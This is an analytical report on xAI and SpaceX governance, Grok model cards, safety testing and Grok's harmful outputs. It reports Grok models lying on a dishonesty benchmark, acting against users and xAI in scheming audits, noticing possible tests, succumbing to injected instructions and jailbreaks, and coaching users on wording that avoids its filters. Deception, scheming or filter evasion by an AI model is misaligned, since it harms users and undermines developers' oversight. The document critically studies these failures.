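Anthropic's rent relieves more pressure on the lab than Starlink's income does. SpaceX earns the rent whether or not it has a new Grok model to sell, so Musk could delay a release of the chatbot without losing it. Morningstar took the deal as a sign that Grok is not SpaceX's main advantage, since otherwise Anthropic would be the last company allowed to rent the machines that train Grok. The rent is not guaranteed for the full three years of the contract, because either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after the first three months. Anthropic could therefore end a large source of SpaceX's revenue, and Musk could take a large amount of computing power away from a competitor.

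Musk also has personal reasons to expand quickly, including in AI. A billion of his unvested shares depend on SpaceX reaching a series of market values and establishing a Mars colony of at least a million people. The other 302 million, worth about $41 billion at the offering price, depend on SpaceX reaching further market values and running data centers beyond Earth that deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year.

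Shareholders cannot outvote Musk, but they can sell their shares. By early August the stock had fallen about 50% from its peak of $211, and it dropped again after SpaceX reported its second-quarter spending, according to Fortune. A lower share price makes it more expensive to pay for acquisitions in stock, as SpaceX did with Cursor, and leaves Musk further from earning his awards. These investors were worried that SpaceX was spending too much for too little return. They might welcome a smaller data center, but a delayed product would worry them further.

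SpaceX will probably depend on such investors for years. Gerut cites analysts who expect its capital spending to rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197 billion in 2028, and its debt to reach $350 billion in 2029. Lenders already impose conditions, including limits on dividends. Musk might instead turn to Tesla for funding. In October 2026 he said a merger of the two companies would be a good idea, and each board formed a special committee to study closer ties, as Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger* reported. A merger would bring in Tesla's cash, but also its shareholders, who did not invest in Tesla to finance an AI lab on this scale.

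### What investors objected to

On May 13, 2026, a week before SpaceX published its registration statement, California's public pension fund CalPERS and the comptrollers of New York City and New York State wrote to Musk and two of his deputies. Working from press reports, they argued that no company of this size had ever come to the US markets with rules so favorable to management. They objected to the ten-vote shares, the exemptions for controlled companies, and the rule that in effect let only Musk dismiss himself. Tully found that the filing contained every provision they criticized.

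They also objected to limits on lawsuits, which matter because courts are one of the few checks that founder control normally leaves intact. To sue on SpaceX's behalf over mismanagement, a shareholder or group must own 3% of the company, worth about $53 billion at the offering price. Tully thought only Musk would qualify, but the filing shows Gracias's funds own 3.8%. Gracias sits on the board, so he is unlikely to sue. Ordinary investors would have to combine very large holdings.

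The letter described the planned system as mandatory arbitration, in which private arbitrators decide claims instead of judges. SpaceX's amended filing of June 3 is somewhat milder, because disputes go first to the Texas Business Court, then to arbitration if that court declines them, and judges can correct an arbitrator's legal errors. But shareholders give up jury trials and cannot bring class actions without the company's consent. According to Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*, lawyers expect a court challenge and warn that SpaceX could face an impractical number of separate arbitrations. These limits apply to shareholders, so they do not stop members of the public from suing over harm from Grok.

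Before SpaceX's listing, SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, warned of an inflated valuation and poor transparency, as Law360's *Activist Warns SpaceX Investors Over Valuation, Governance* reported. On June 16, four days after trading began, SOC told the Securities and Exchange Commission that SpaceX had not disclosed the departure of most of xAI's co-founders between February and late March, or a March post in which Musk wrote that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". SOC argued that these events should have led SpaceX to consider whether xAI's assets were still worth the value recorded in its accounts.

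SOC owns no SpaceX stock and had campaigned against the offering, so it was not neutral. SpaceX had warned investors in general terms about personnel changes and reorganizations in its AI business, and it did not immediately answer Bloomberg Government's request for comment. Still, the departures matter for safety as well as for the accounts, because co-founders are among the few employees with enough standing to argue with a founder whom the board cannot overrule. SOC's letter does not establish why they left, and disagreement over safety is only one possibility.

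SpaceX told investors that Musk's control would "limit or preclude" their influence. It defended the arrangement mainly as protection against hostile takeovers, since a bidder who cannot buy control outright has to negotiate, which may produce a better price for all shareholders. The company also argued that its rules on lawsuits would make the application of Texas law more consistent.

Supporters of founder control also argue that it lets a company be patient. In *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, Tian (2026) notes that Warren Buffett and Alphabet's founders used similar voting power to finance bets that took a decade to pay off, though other founders have used it to entrench failure. SpaceX's plans for Mars and for data centers in orbit need patient owners. Musk could also use his voting control to spend an extra year testing a model, but his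 reasons for building AI, his pay and the lab's spending all push him toward speed.

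## Grok releases and the missing safety documents

A lab in a hurry can skip safety tests, keep the results private, or publish them only after releasing the model. Skipping tests is the worst of these failures, because then even the lab does not know what it is releasing. A lab that tests without publishing may have been careful, but outsiders cannot check. Late publication lets them check eventually. Critics have accused xAI of not testing and of not publishing. The evidence that it published late, or not at all, is much stronger than the evidence that it did not test.

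### The release record

In xAI's *Trust & Safety*, the company promises a detailed model card for each of its frontier models. It has kept that promise unevenly:

| Model | Released | Date on card | Days after release | Tests reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February 17, 2025 | None by July 2025 | – | None |
| Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | 42 | Refusals, jailbreaks, hijacking, dishonesty, political bias, biology, chemistry, hacking, persuasion |
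| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 28, 2025 | August 26, 2025 | 2 days before | Misuse, harmful tendencies, dangerous capabilities |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 19, 2025 | September 19, 2025 | 0 | Refusals, among others |
| Grok 4.1 | November 17, 2025 | November 17, 2025 | 0 | Refusals, among others |
| Grok 4.20 | February 17, 2026 (reported) | April 7, 2026 | 49 | Most of the Grok 4 tests, plus sabotage and awareness of being tested |
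| Grok 4.3 | By May 27, 2026 | Unconfirmed | – | Unconfirmed |
| Grok 4.5 | July 8, 2026 | July 14, 2026 | 6 | Hacking, biology, chemistry, jailbreaks, refusals, self-harm, political bias, dishonesty |
| Grok 4.6 | August 12, 2026 | August 12, 2026 | 0 | As for Grok 4.5, without political bias |
| Grok 4.7 | September 21, 2026 | Unconfirmed | – | Blocking of dangerous biology and hacking requests |

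xAI marked the Grok 4 card "last updated" on August 20, so an earlier version of the card may have existed. But Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, found none on July 17 and reported that earlier versions of Grok had also come out without published safety tests.

The release date for Grok 4.20 comes from a blog post, PromptPulse's *Grok 4.20 Review 2026* (2026), so the 49-day gap is provisional. xAI's card confirms only that the model was public by April 7. For Grok 4.3, Google Cloud's *Grok 4.3* gives the date a preview became available on Google's service, and xAI may have released the model elsewhere before that.

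Grok 4.5 launched without a card, as *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (Park, 2026) reported. Park's byline is labeled "Forkast mind", so the author may be an AI, but SpaceXAI's launch post, *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026), supports the claim. The post covers coding scores, speed and price, and mentions neither a card nor a safety test. The card followed six days later.

### The Grok 4 dispute

xAI launched Grok 4 late on July 9, 2025, a few hours after the chief executive of X resigned and soon after an earlier version of Grok had posted antisemitic replies there, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI sets AI benchmark records with new reasoning-optimized Grok 4* (2025).

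Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible"* reports that two safety researchers at competing labs publicly objected to xAI's conduct. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave at OpenAI, wrote that he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor, but that "it's not about competition". He called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible" and wrote that there was no system card and no information about any tests for dangerous capabilities. He added that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, and that it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training.

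Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch "reckless". He said that OpenAI and Google also had problems with their safety reporting, but that they at least assessed their models before release and documented the findings, while xAI did not.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that it was false to say the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. xAI's representatives did not answer Nolan's questions about whether a card existed, and nobody at the company had explained why it had not published one.

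Barak and Marks worked for companies that stood to gain from damage to xAI's reputation. However, anyone could check whether xAI had published a card, and xAI soon confirmed one of Marks's observations, that Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI explained that when a user asked what Grok thought, the model reasoned that it should match whatever xAI or Musk had said. The company then changed Grok's instructions. A tester could have found this before launch by asking Grok 4 for its opinion, so even if xAI tested for dangerous capabilities, it probably did not test ordinary behavior thoroughly.

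xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) finally gave details, and described the model's expert-level biology as the area of highest concern. The version of Grok 4 on xAI's website scored 71% on the text-only questions of a test on fixing problems in laboratory work with viruses, while human experts scored 22%. Grok 4 also solved 43% of a set of hacking challenges, although outside testers judged that it could not carry out a complete attack as well as a human professional.

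xAI measured dishonesty with a benchmark called MASK. A tester first asks the model a question in a situation where lying would help it, then asks separately what it believes, and counts a lie if the two answers conflict. Grok 4 lied on 43% of the questions.

The card also supports part of Barak's complaint. xAI wrote that previous generations of Grok would help with serious crimes. For Grok 4, it put its refusal policy into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and added filters for requests about biological and chemical weapons. With these safeguards, Grok 4 answered no more than 1% of harmful requests in ordinary chat, even when testers used jailbreaks, prompts written to get around safeguards.

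These results describe the Grok 4 that customers were using in August. The card does not give dates for the tests or the added safeguards, so it does not show whether Hendrycks was right about what happened before July 9. His account is plausible because he advised xAI and knew the tests well, having co-written the virology test, MASK and a third benchmark in the card. But either xAI had the virology results at launch and waited six weeks to disclose that the model outscored human experts, or it released the model without knowing that it did.

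xAI was more explicit about its next model. In xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days after the Grok 4 card, it stated that it had run its tests before release. It used the final version of the model to test for misuse and harmful tendencies, and a nearly final version to test for dangerous capabilities. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), which rates the overall risk as low, and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) both carry the date of the launch.

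Even when xAI published its model cards on time, it was not open in other respects. In December 2025, Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gave the company a zero for how it tells users that their data helps train its models.

### What the cards tested, and what they left out

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published about seven weeks late, contains the most thorough work on whether Grok might act against its users or its developer. xAI let outside evaluators audit an early version for deception and scheming. It also built an automated audit that put the model into realistic situations and pressured it to misbehave. Grok 4.20 worked against its user in 14% of the relevant scenarios and against xAI in 4%, down from 23% and 12% for Grok 4. The model remarked in 9% of all scenarios that it might be in a test, and xAI acknowledged that it might also have suspected this without writing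 it down.

Grok 4.20 appears to have done worse than Grok 4 on two safety tests, according to their model cards. It complied with 30% of the tasks in AgentHarm, a benchmark covering fraud, cybercrime and harassment, compared with 14% for Grok 4. In AgentDojo, which hides hostile instructions in the material a model works with, attacks succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 2% for Grok 4. xAI left Grok 4's figures for these two tests out of its new table, although it compared the two models on most other tests. Some of the gap may come from the test setup, because xAI had tested Grok 4 with a protective system prompt. Still, xAI concluded that Grok 4.20 posed no significantly greater risk than earlier models, and readers had to check the Grok 4 card to see a reason to doubt this.

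The card also contradicts itself on one biology test. xAI wrote that Grok 4.20 did worse than humans on questions about genetic cloning, but the card's table shows the model scoring 67% and humans 60%.

The next card, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), had a different emphasis. Its stated primary purpose was to detail what the model could do and where it was most useful. The revised version spends 14 pages on coding, engineering, office work, research and search, and eight on safety. It contains no audit for sabotage and no test of persuasion. It treats Grok's ability to help train new versions of itself purely as a strength, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic also test it as a possible danger. The reported rate of dishonesty fell from 27% for Grok 4.20 to 0.67% for Grok 4.5, but the two figures are not comparable because SpaceXAI had changed the test so that obvious role-playing no longer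 counted as lying.

When SpaceXAI revised the card on July 20, it changed how it described some of the biology tests but left the scores the same. It had first reported running a set of questions about hazardous knowledge with safeguards on. In the revision, it reported that safeguards were off for those questions, and Grok 4.5's score on the biology questions remained 90.9%. The difference matters because safeguards can block answers and make a model look less capable than it is.

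The revision also corrected a misleading comparison. The first version gave Anthropic's Opus 4.8 a zero on a hacking test because the model had refused the tasks, and ranked Grok 4.5 first. The revision used Anthropic's own figure of 78.1% and added two stronger models, which moved Grok to third. But the scores for a search test now match those for an unrelated database test, which looks like a copying error.

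SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) bears the same date as the launch, which SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) also reported on August 12. Five days later SpaceXAI corrected some results, including those for hacking requests, self-harm and dishonesty, and listed the changes at the front. The corrected results are mixed:

| Test (lower is better) | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
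|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers under standard jailbreaks | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| Harmful answers on StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak test | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Failures in conversations about self-harm | 0.50% | 0.84% |
| Dishonesty under pressure | 0.67% | 1.90% |

SpaceXAI dropped the test for political bias, on which Grok 4.5 had shown bias 20.4% of the time. It reported that outside evaluators had confirmed its findings on hacking, but did not name them. It also said Grok 4.6 was below its safety thresholds for dangerous biological knowledge, but did not say what score would cross them. Grok 4.6 got 67% on the virology test, about three times the human expert score that xAI had cited a year earlier.

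The evidence for Grok 4.7's safety upgrades comes from the company's own announcement. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reported new safeguards and record results on two tests of whether a model blocks dangerous requests in biology and hacking. SpaceXAI created the hacking test, HackerBench, for internal use, so a record on it is weak evidence until somebody else runs the test.

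### What xAI promised and what the law requires

xAI has made voluntary promises and has also come under laws in California and the European Union:

| Source of the duty | What the company must provide | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | A public safety framework, and openness about capabilities and risks | February 2025 for the framework; none for each model | None |
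| California's SB 53, from January 2026 | A public framework, and a public report on each new frontier model | By the model's release | $1 million per violation |
| Safety chapter of the EU code of practice, signed in 2025 | A framework and a report on each model, for the EU's AI Office | By the model's release in the EU | Under the EU's AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher |

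At the Seoul summit, xAI and 15 other companies promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. As Nolan noted, they also promised to disclose their models' capabilities and unsuitable uses, and to be open about their risk assessments. The commitments allow exceptions for commercial secrets, and nobody can enforce them.

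xAI met the February 2025 deadline with a draft framework. The draft applied only to future models that the company had not yet begun to develop, so it did not cover Grok 3, which came out the same month. xAI promised a revised version within three months, missed that date, and published the final version on August 20, the date on the Grok 4 card. It had therefore launched Grok 4 with neither a card nor a finished framework.

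xAI's final framework required a model to keep its rate of lying on the MASK questions below 50%. Grok 4 met that limit with a rate of 43%. Such a loose limit is unlikely to stop a release.

xAI replaced this document with xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated December 31, 2025, the day before SB 53 took effect. The new framework repeats the law's definition of catastrophic risk, down to the clause about a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The date and the wording suggest that xAI wrote it to comply with the law.

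SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. By the time such a developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A model card can contain this information. If Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5 exceed the computing threshold, their cards appear to have missed the legal deadline, unless the company had published the same information elsewhere. The cards do not state how much computing was used to train either model.

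Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. SpaceX's AI segment took in $1 million about every 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so a single fine of that size would hardly matter. The EU's maximum is far more serious, at 3% of annual revenue, or about $560 million based on SpaceX's 2025 figures.

The EU code is less useful to the public because companies send their model reports to the AI Office. They have to publish a summary only when necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, so a late public model card does not prove that xAI broke the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and objected that other parts of the code and the AI Act would harm innovation.

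European rules may still have influenced when xAI published. The EU's obligations for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025. xAI dated the Grok 4 card 18 days later and stated in it that the tested versions were available in the EU. Models already on sale had until August 2027 to comply, so the law did not force xAI to hurry. In July 2026, SpaceXAI initially kept Grok 4.5 out of the EU and expected to offer it there in mid-July, about when the card appeared. The company did not explain the delay, but it may have been preparing the documents for the AI Office.

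California's attorney general and the European Commission both opened investigations in January 2026 into sexual images involving Grok. It is unclear whether either authority has also examined the late model cards.

### Late documents at OpenAI and Google

Labs with other owners have also released models without safety documents. OpenAI, whose nonprofit board holds formal control, released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, without a system card, saying the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, calling it experimental, and published a short model card 22 days later.

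These cases weaken the argument that Musk's control caused the delays at xAI. All three companies were competing to release models quickly, and writing a card takes staff time just when a launch is most urgent. Google is an imperfect comparison, because the two founders of its parent company, Alphabet, together hold a majority of the votes. But neither can decide alone, and OpenAI has no controlling shareholder.

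Up to August 2025, xAI's record was worse than OpenAI's or Google's. OpenAI's excuse for GPT-4.1 lets a developer avoid publishing by deciding for itself which models count as frontier, but OpenAI did publish cards for its most capable models. xAI could not have used that excuse for Grok 4, which it presented as a record-setting flagship. xAI's delay was also nearly twice as long as Google's, and Google had already published safety information about earlier models, while xAI had published nothing comparable about Grok 3. From August to November, xAI published three cards in a row on time, which was better than Google's record that spring.

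### Did listing the shares change anything?

Grok 4.5 was the company's first release after SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted. Its card came six days after launch, and the card for Grok 4.6 came on launch day. Grok 4.20's card had taken 49 days, so this is a large improvement, but it rests on only two cards. xAI had also published just as promptly in the autumn of 2025, when it was a private company, and the listing cannot explain those earlier cards.

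Legal pressure also increased on August 2, 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. That date fell between the late card for Grok 4.5 and the punctual one for Grok 4.6. SpaceXAI may have published the second card faster because of the Commission's new power, its own new shareholders, or its staff's added practice.

The open corrections are better evidence that the stock market listing had an effect. SpaceXAI revised both cards within a week and itemized the changes to the second. A listed company can face legal claims if it misleads investors, and the cards contain many comparisons with competitors that an investor might rely on. But customers choosing a coding model would also want accurate figures, so the listing is only a possible explanation.

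Shareholders have less reason to demand the tests that matter most for safety. Investors can sell over a false claim about coding, but few are likely to sell because a model card does not mention sabotage. The model cards published after the listing gave more pages to commercial uses and left out the sabotage audit that xAI had run as a private company.

Musk controlled the company throughout, so his control alone cannot explain why the delay fell from 42 days to zero, rose to 49 and fell again. The weakening hypothesis still fits the timing of several documents. xAI published its first card after public criticism and new European rules, and rewrote its framework just before a California law took effect. A lab whose directors could insist on a card before launch might not have needed outside pressure. But the cards and public statements don't show whether anyone at xAI asked Musk to hold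 Grok 4 until its card was ready.

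## Grok's harmful outputs and the staff who objected

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges that he and others advised the company to build safeguards into Grok 4 before its release, and that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder, resisted. If Kim is right, people at xAI objected in July 2025 but did not get their way. Grok posted antisemitic messages that same month, and from December people used it to make sexualized images of real people, including children. Both episodes raise the question of whether anyone at the company besides Musk could have stopped them.

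### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

In June 2025 Musk complained on X that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. On July 4 he announced a large improvement. Two days later xAI added an instruction to Grok's published system prompt not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On July 8 Grok praised Hitler in public replies on X, called itself "MechaHitler" and made insinuations about people with Jewish surnames. xAI deleted posts, removed the new instruction and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text.

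Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been too eager to please its users. On July 12 xAI apologized and traced the posts to an update made late on July 7, which had restored old instructions. The instructions told Grok not to fear offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the post it was answering, which led it to echo extremist users. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI said the underlying model was not at fault.

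The revived instructions and the line added on July 6 both pushed Grok in the direction Musk had publicly demanded, but this does not prove that he approved either change.

xAI had also promised better controls two months earlier. In May 2025 Grok inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt and promised that staff could no longer make such changes without review, and that a team would monitor Grok around the clock. The July update either passed that review or went around it. If the monitors were at work, they took most of a day to stop the posts.

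Musk launched Grok 4 late on July 9, little more than a day after xAI silenced the bot and three days before the company published its explanation. He may already have known the cause.

### Devin Kim's lawsuit

Kim sued xAI and SpaceX on June 9, 2026, in the Superior Court of Santa Clara County, California. He claims that xAI fired him for raising safety concerns, in violation of state whistleblower laws. *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), filed by his lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, gives the most detailed public account of how xAI responded to internal objections. It gives only Kim's side, and its allegations are unproven.

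Kim joined in April 2024, when xAI had about thirty employees, and at first reported directly to Musk. In December 2024 he became head of research tools and began reporting to Ba. He lists these objections:

| When | What Kim says he raised | With whom |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Too few resources for safety, after xAI released an image generator | Ba and Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser |
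| January 2025 | Grok might give usable help with bombs or biological weapons | Hendrycks, and also Ba |
| June 2025 onward | Political bias, and unequal treatment of racial groups | Ba |
| July 2025 | Stronger tests for biological risk, and training to refuse dangerous questions | Keiran Paster, who led a research team |

His request for *stronger* biological tests fits Hendrycks's public statement that month that xAI had run some tests for dangerous capabilities, and suggests that at least one insider thought those tests inadequate.

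According to Kim, Ba answered such concerns by calling AI safety "useless", and had said earlier that AI would kill everyone anyway. Ba dismissed Kim on September 15, 2025, the same week Kim had planned to present his work on bias to xAI's leaders.

Kim does not blame Musk for this. He says Musk expected the company to obey the law and test its models properly, but Ba ignored him. Kim alleges that in August 2025 Ba misdescribed a coding model to avoid tests that European law required, until Musk intervened. The model was apparently Grok Code Fast 1, the only Grok model known to have a model card dated before its release. Musk's intervention may explain the early date, although Kim does not make that connection.

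If the story is true, founder control helped safety on that occasion, because a founder with final authority can overrule a reckless deputy. But he can do so only if he learns of the problem, and Kim describes a company in which the deputy could dismiss the person reporting it. Musk did have some information, because Kim says he was still reporting his progress on bias to Musk and other leaders in September 2025, the month Ba dismissed him.

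Kim's portrait of Musk calls for caution, because an employee who claims retaliation has a stronger case if he was carrying out the owner's orders. TechCrunch reported in *xAI fired an engineer who raised alarms about Grok safety* (2026) that Kim had also just become president of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks, who directs that nonprofit, appears in the complaint as an ally. The companies did not immediately respond to TechCrunch. Ba had left xAI earlier in 2026.

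Even in this friendly account, Kim's lawyers trace the July posts partly to Musk. They write that he wanted models that rejected anything he perceived as "woke", and that xAI tried to achieve this with clumsy instructions when it should have fixed the model's biases. xAI maintains that the model had nothing to do with the posts.

### Sexualized images of real people

xAI launched an image and video generator, Grok Imagine, in August 2025 with a "spicy" mode for sexual content. In December it gave all users of X tools for generating and editing images, according to the Virginia lawsuit that OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) describes. A stranger could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to undress the person in it, and Grok would post the result publicly. The person in the photograph had no say.

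The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, randomly sampled 20,000 images from about 4.6 million that Grok posted over 11 days, starting on December 29. Based on the sample, it estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times separately estimated at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women over nine days.

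The estimate for children is less precise. It implies only about 100 such images in the sample, so chance alone could move it by a fifth in either direction. CCDH is also an opponent of Musk's. X sued it in 2023 over earlier research, and a judge dismissed the case. But the Times reached a figure of the same order of magnitude, so the broad scale is well supported.

Musk said in January that he was aware of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok and that it refuses illegal requests, according to The Express Tribune's *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026). His denial could be literally true even if CCDH's estimate is right, because CCDH counted sexualized images, which include people in underwear or swimwear. New Mexico's lawyers contradict him by alleging that Grok made child sexual abuse material of real children.

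The company introduced its main restrictions in two steps, under growing pressure from governments:

| Date in 2026 | Outside pressure | What X and xAI did |
|---|---|---|
| January 8 | The European Commission ordered X to preserve documents about Grok | – |
| January 9 | – | Limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers |
| January 10–11 | Indonesia, then Malaysia, blocked Grok | – |
| January 12 | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation | – |
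| January 14 | California's attorney general opened an investigation | Blocked edits on X that put real people in revealing clothing, for all users; blocked generating such images where they are illegal |
| January 16 | California sent a cease-and-desist letter | – |
| January 23–February 1 | Malaysia, then Indonesia, restored access | Had given both governments assurances |
| January 26 | The European Commission opened a formal investigation | – |

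Axios' *California orders Musk's xAI to stop allowing fake sexualized images of minors* (2026) gives the two California dates. California's cease and desist letter to xAI was based on several state laws, including criminal statutes on images of minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*.

The first step still let subscribers make the images, and Virginia's lawyers argue that the limit mainly let the company profit from them. The second step went further, but Reuters found in February that Grok still made sexualized images of people even when told that they had not consented, according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok* (2026). Investigators for Virginia's attorney general say that Grok's replies even included advice on which words to avoid so as not to trigger its filters.

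### Musk's part and the size of the safety staff

Musk publicly promised a less restrained Grok, announced its changes himself, and responded to some of the edited pictures with laughing emojis in the first days of January. On January 3, he also warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

Evidence about Musk's private decisions comes mostly from unnamed people. CNN reported on January 8 that, according to one source, he had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" and had complained at a recent meeting about restrictions on Grok Imagine. Three members of xAI's small safety team had announced their departures in the preceding weeks, but their reasons are not on record. In February, The Washington Post reported that only two or three people had worked on safety for most of 2025, and The Verge quoted a former employee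 who called safety a "dead org" at xAI.

Former employees who speak anonymously may have grievances, but Kim gave his name, and his account is consistent with the team being tiny. The head of research tools and an outside adviser were studying Grok's racial bias as their own project, and Kim felt he needed a research leader's backing because the subject was so sensitive at xAI. He says he first complained about resources when an image generator was released, a year before the scandal.

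In January, xAI answered reporters' questions with an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies." In November 2026, X's safety team said it had blocked prompts that could produce such images and had worked with law enforcement. It also said the people who made the images had deliberately broken X's terms and worked hard to get around its safeguards. SpaceX is suing at least two people in the United States whom it accuses of misusing Grok in this way.

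Some users no doubt did work to evade the safeguards. But until mid-January many of them only had to ask.

### New Mexico's suit against Musk

New Mexico sued on December 1, 2026, in the First Judicial District Court in Santa Fe. *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children* (Faisal, 2026) lists the defendants as Musk, SpaceX, X.AI Corp., X Corp., X Payments and SpaceX Super Intelligence, SpaceX's new name for SpaceXAI since October. In its 83-page complaint, quoted at length in MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026), the state alleges that Grok produced "dozens" of sexualized images of adults and children in New Mexico.

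According to Faisal's reporting, the state's lawyers allege that staff, testers and members of the public repeatedly warned Musk and xAI that Grok tended to make such images, sometimes unprompted, and that managers dismissed the warnings. If the state proves this, it will have shown that people raised safety objections but that none of them had the power to act. The attorney general's press release gives no dates for the warnings, which would be far more damaging if they came before December 2025 than if they came during the scandal.

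New Mexico's account of Musk is hard to reconcile with Kim's. Kim says a deputy ignored Musk's orders on safety, while the state says Musk himself received warnings. Both accounts could be true if they concern different products and months. Testimony and internal messages may settle the question if the case goes ahead.

New Mexico brings six claims, including unfair trade practices, exploitation of children's data and public nuisance, and has asked for a jury trial. It wants a permanent injunction, the surrender of profits, and $5,000 for each willful violation of its Unfair Practices Act. If a court counted one violation per image, the penalty for "dozens" of images would be less than $500,000, so the injunction and the profits matter more. The threat is credible because a jury recently found that Meta, another company with a controlling founder, willfully violated the same law. Bot Mutiny's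 *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) had found no answer from the defendants and no hearing date as of December 3.

Virginia and Oregon had sued eight days earlier, the first states to do so. Jay Jones, Virginia's attorney general, alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to push a lagging product to tens of millions of new users, and he calls the weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature". Virginia will need internal documents to support this claim about motive.

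### Which outside pressure worked

Governments had the clearest effect. The limit to subscribers came one day after the European Commission's order, and the broader block came within four days of the first national ban. The timing does not show which government mattered most, and bad publicity was growing throughout. But a ban has a direct commercial cost, and Malaysia and Indonesia restored access only after X gave assurances.

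More than 30 US attorneys general also wrote to xAI in January. They wanted it to remove the existing images, act against the users who made them, and give people on X control over whether Grok could edit their content, according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI*. New Mexico, Oregon and Virginia were among the signatories that later sued.

The lawsuits came after the January restrictions, so courts cannot have caused the restrictions. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued on January 15 (Bloomberg Law, *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images*, 2026). A proposed class action followed on January 23. Its plaintiffs allege that xAI knew of the danger and chose to profit (Bloomberg Law, *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*, 2026). Baltimore sued on March 24, the largest city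 to do so (Stempel, *Baltimore sues Elon Musk’s xAI over Grok sexual ‘deepfakes’*, 2026).

More than a dozen people have now sued xAI. The lawsuits may still lead to changes in Grok, but slowly, as the company is contesting where and whether some claims can proceed. It has asked a federal judge in San José to halt a proposed class action while it tries to move the case to Texas, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. In Britain, where the lawmaker Jess Asato is suing, xAI argues that an obviously fictitious image cannot breach anyone's privacy.

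Apple and Google could have acted faster by removing X and Grok from their app stores, as three US senators asked them to do on January 9. Neither did so that month, and any pressure they applied was private. There was also little public sign of pressure from advertisers. Musk had crudely told those boycotting X in 2023 to go away, and because he had voting control, no shareholder could make him win them back. Commercial pressure in this case favored more restraint, and Musk was free to ignore it, which counts against the strengthening hypothesis that a founder's freedom from such pressure is good for safety.

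Large investors and customers backed xAI while the problems continued. The US Defense Department announced a contract worth up to $200 million with xAI on July 14, 2025, six days after the antisemitic posts, along with similar contracts for competing labs. xAI announced its $20 billion funding round on January 6, 2026, while Grok was still producing the images for anyone who asked. Investors had presumably agreed to the terms earlier, but none is known to have pulled out.

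Going public forced SpaceX to be more candid about Grok, and it listed the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes among the business risks in its registration statement. It had set aside roughly $530 million for litigation, a little under 3% of its 2025 revenue, though that figure is not an estimate for the images alone. Disclosure laws require a company to tell investors about a dangerous feature but don't require it to remove the feature. The warning may make the feature easier to keep, because shareholders who bought after reading it will find it harder to claim that the company misled them.

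### Was founder control the cause?

A young company growing this fast could have made some of these mistakes under any owner. xAI went from about thirty employees to thousands within roughly a year and a half, and it could plausibly have left a forgotten instruction in old code by accident. The company's youth explains the images less well. By then xAI had apologized for one scandal and raised about $22 billion in shares and debt, so it could have afforded many more than two or three safety staff.

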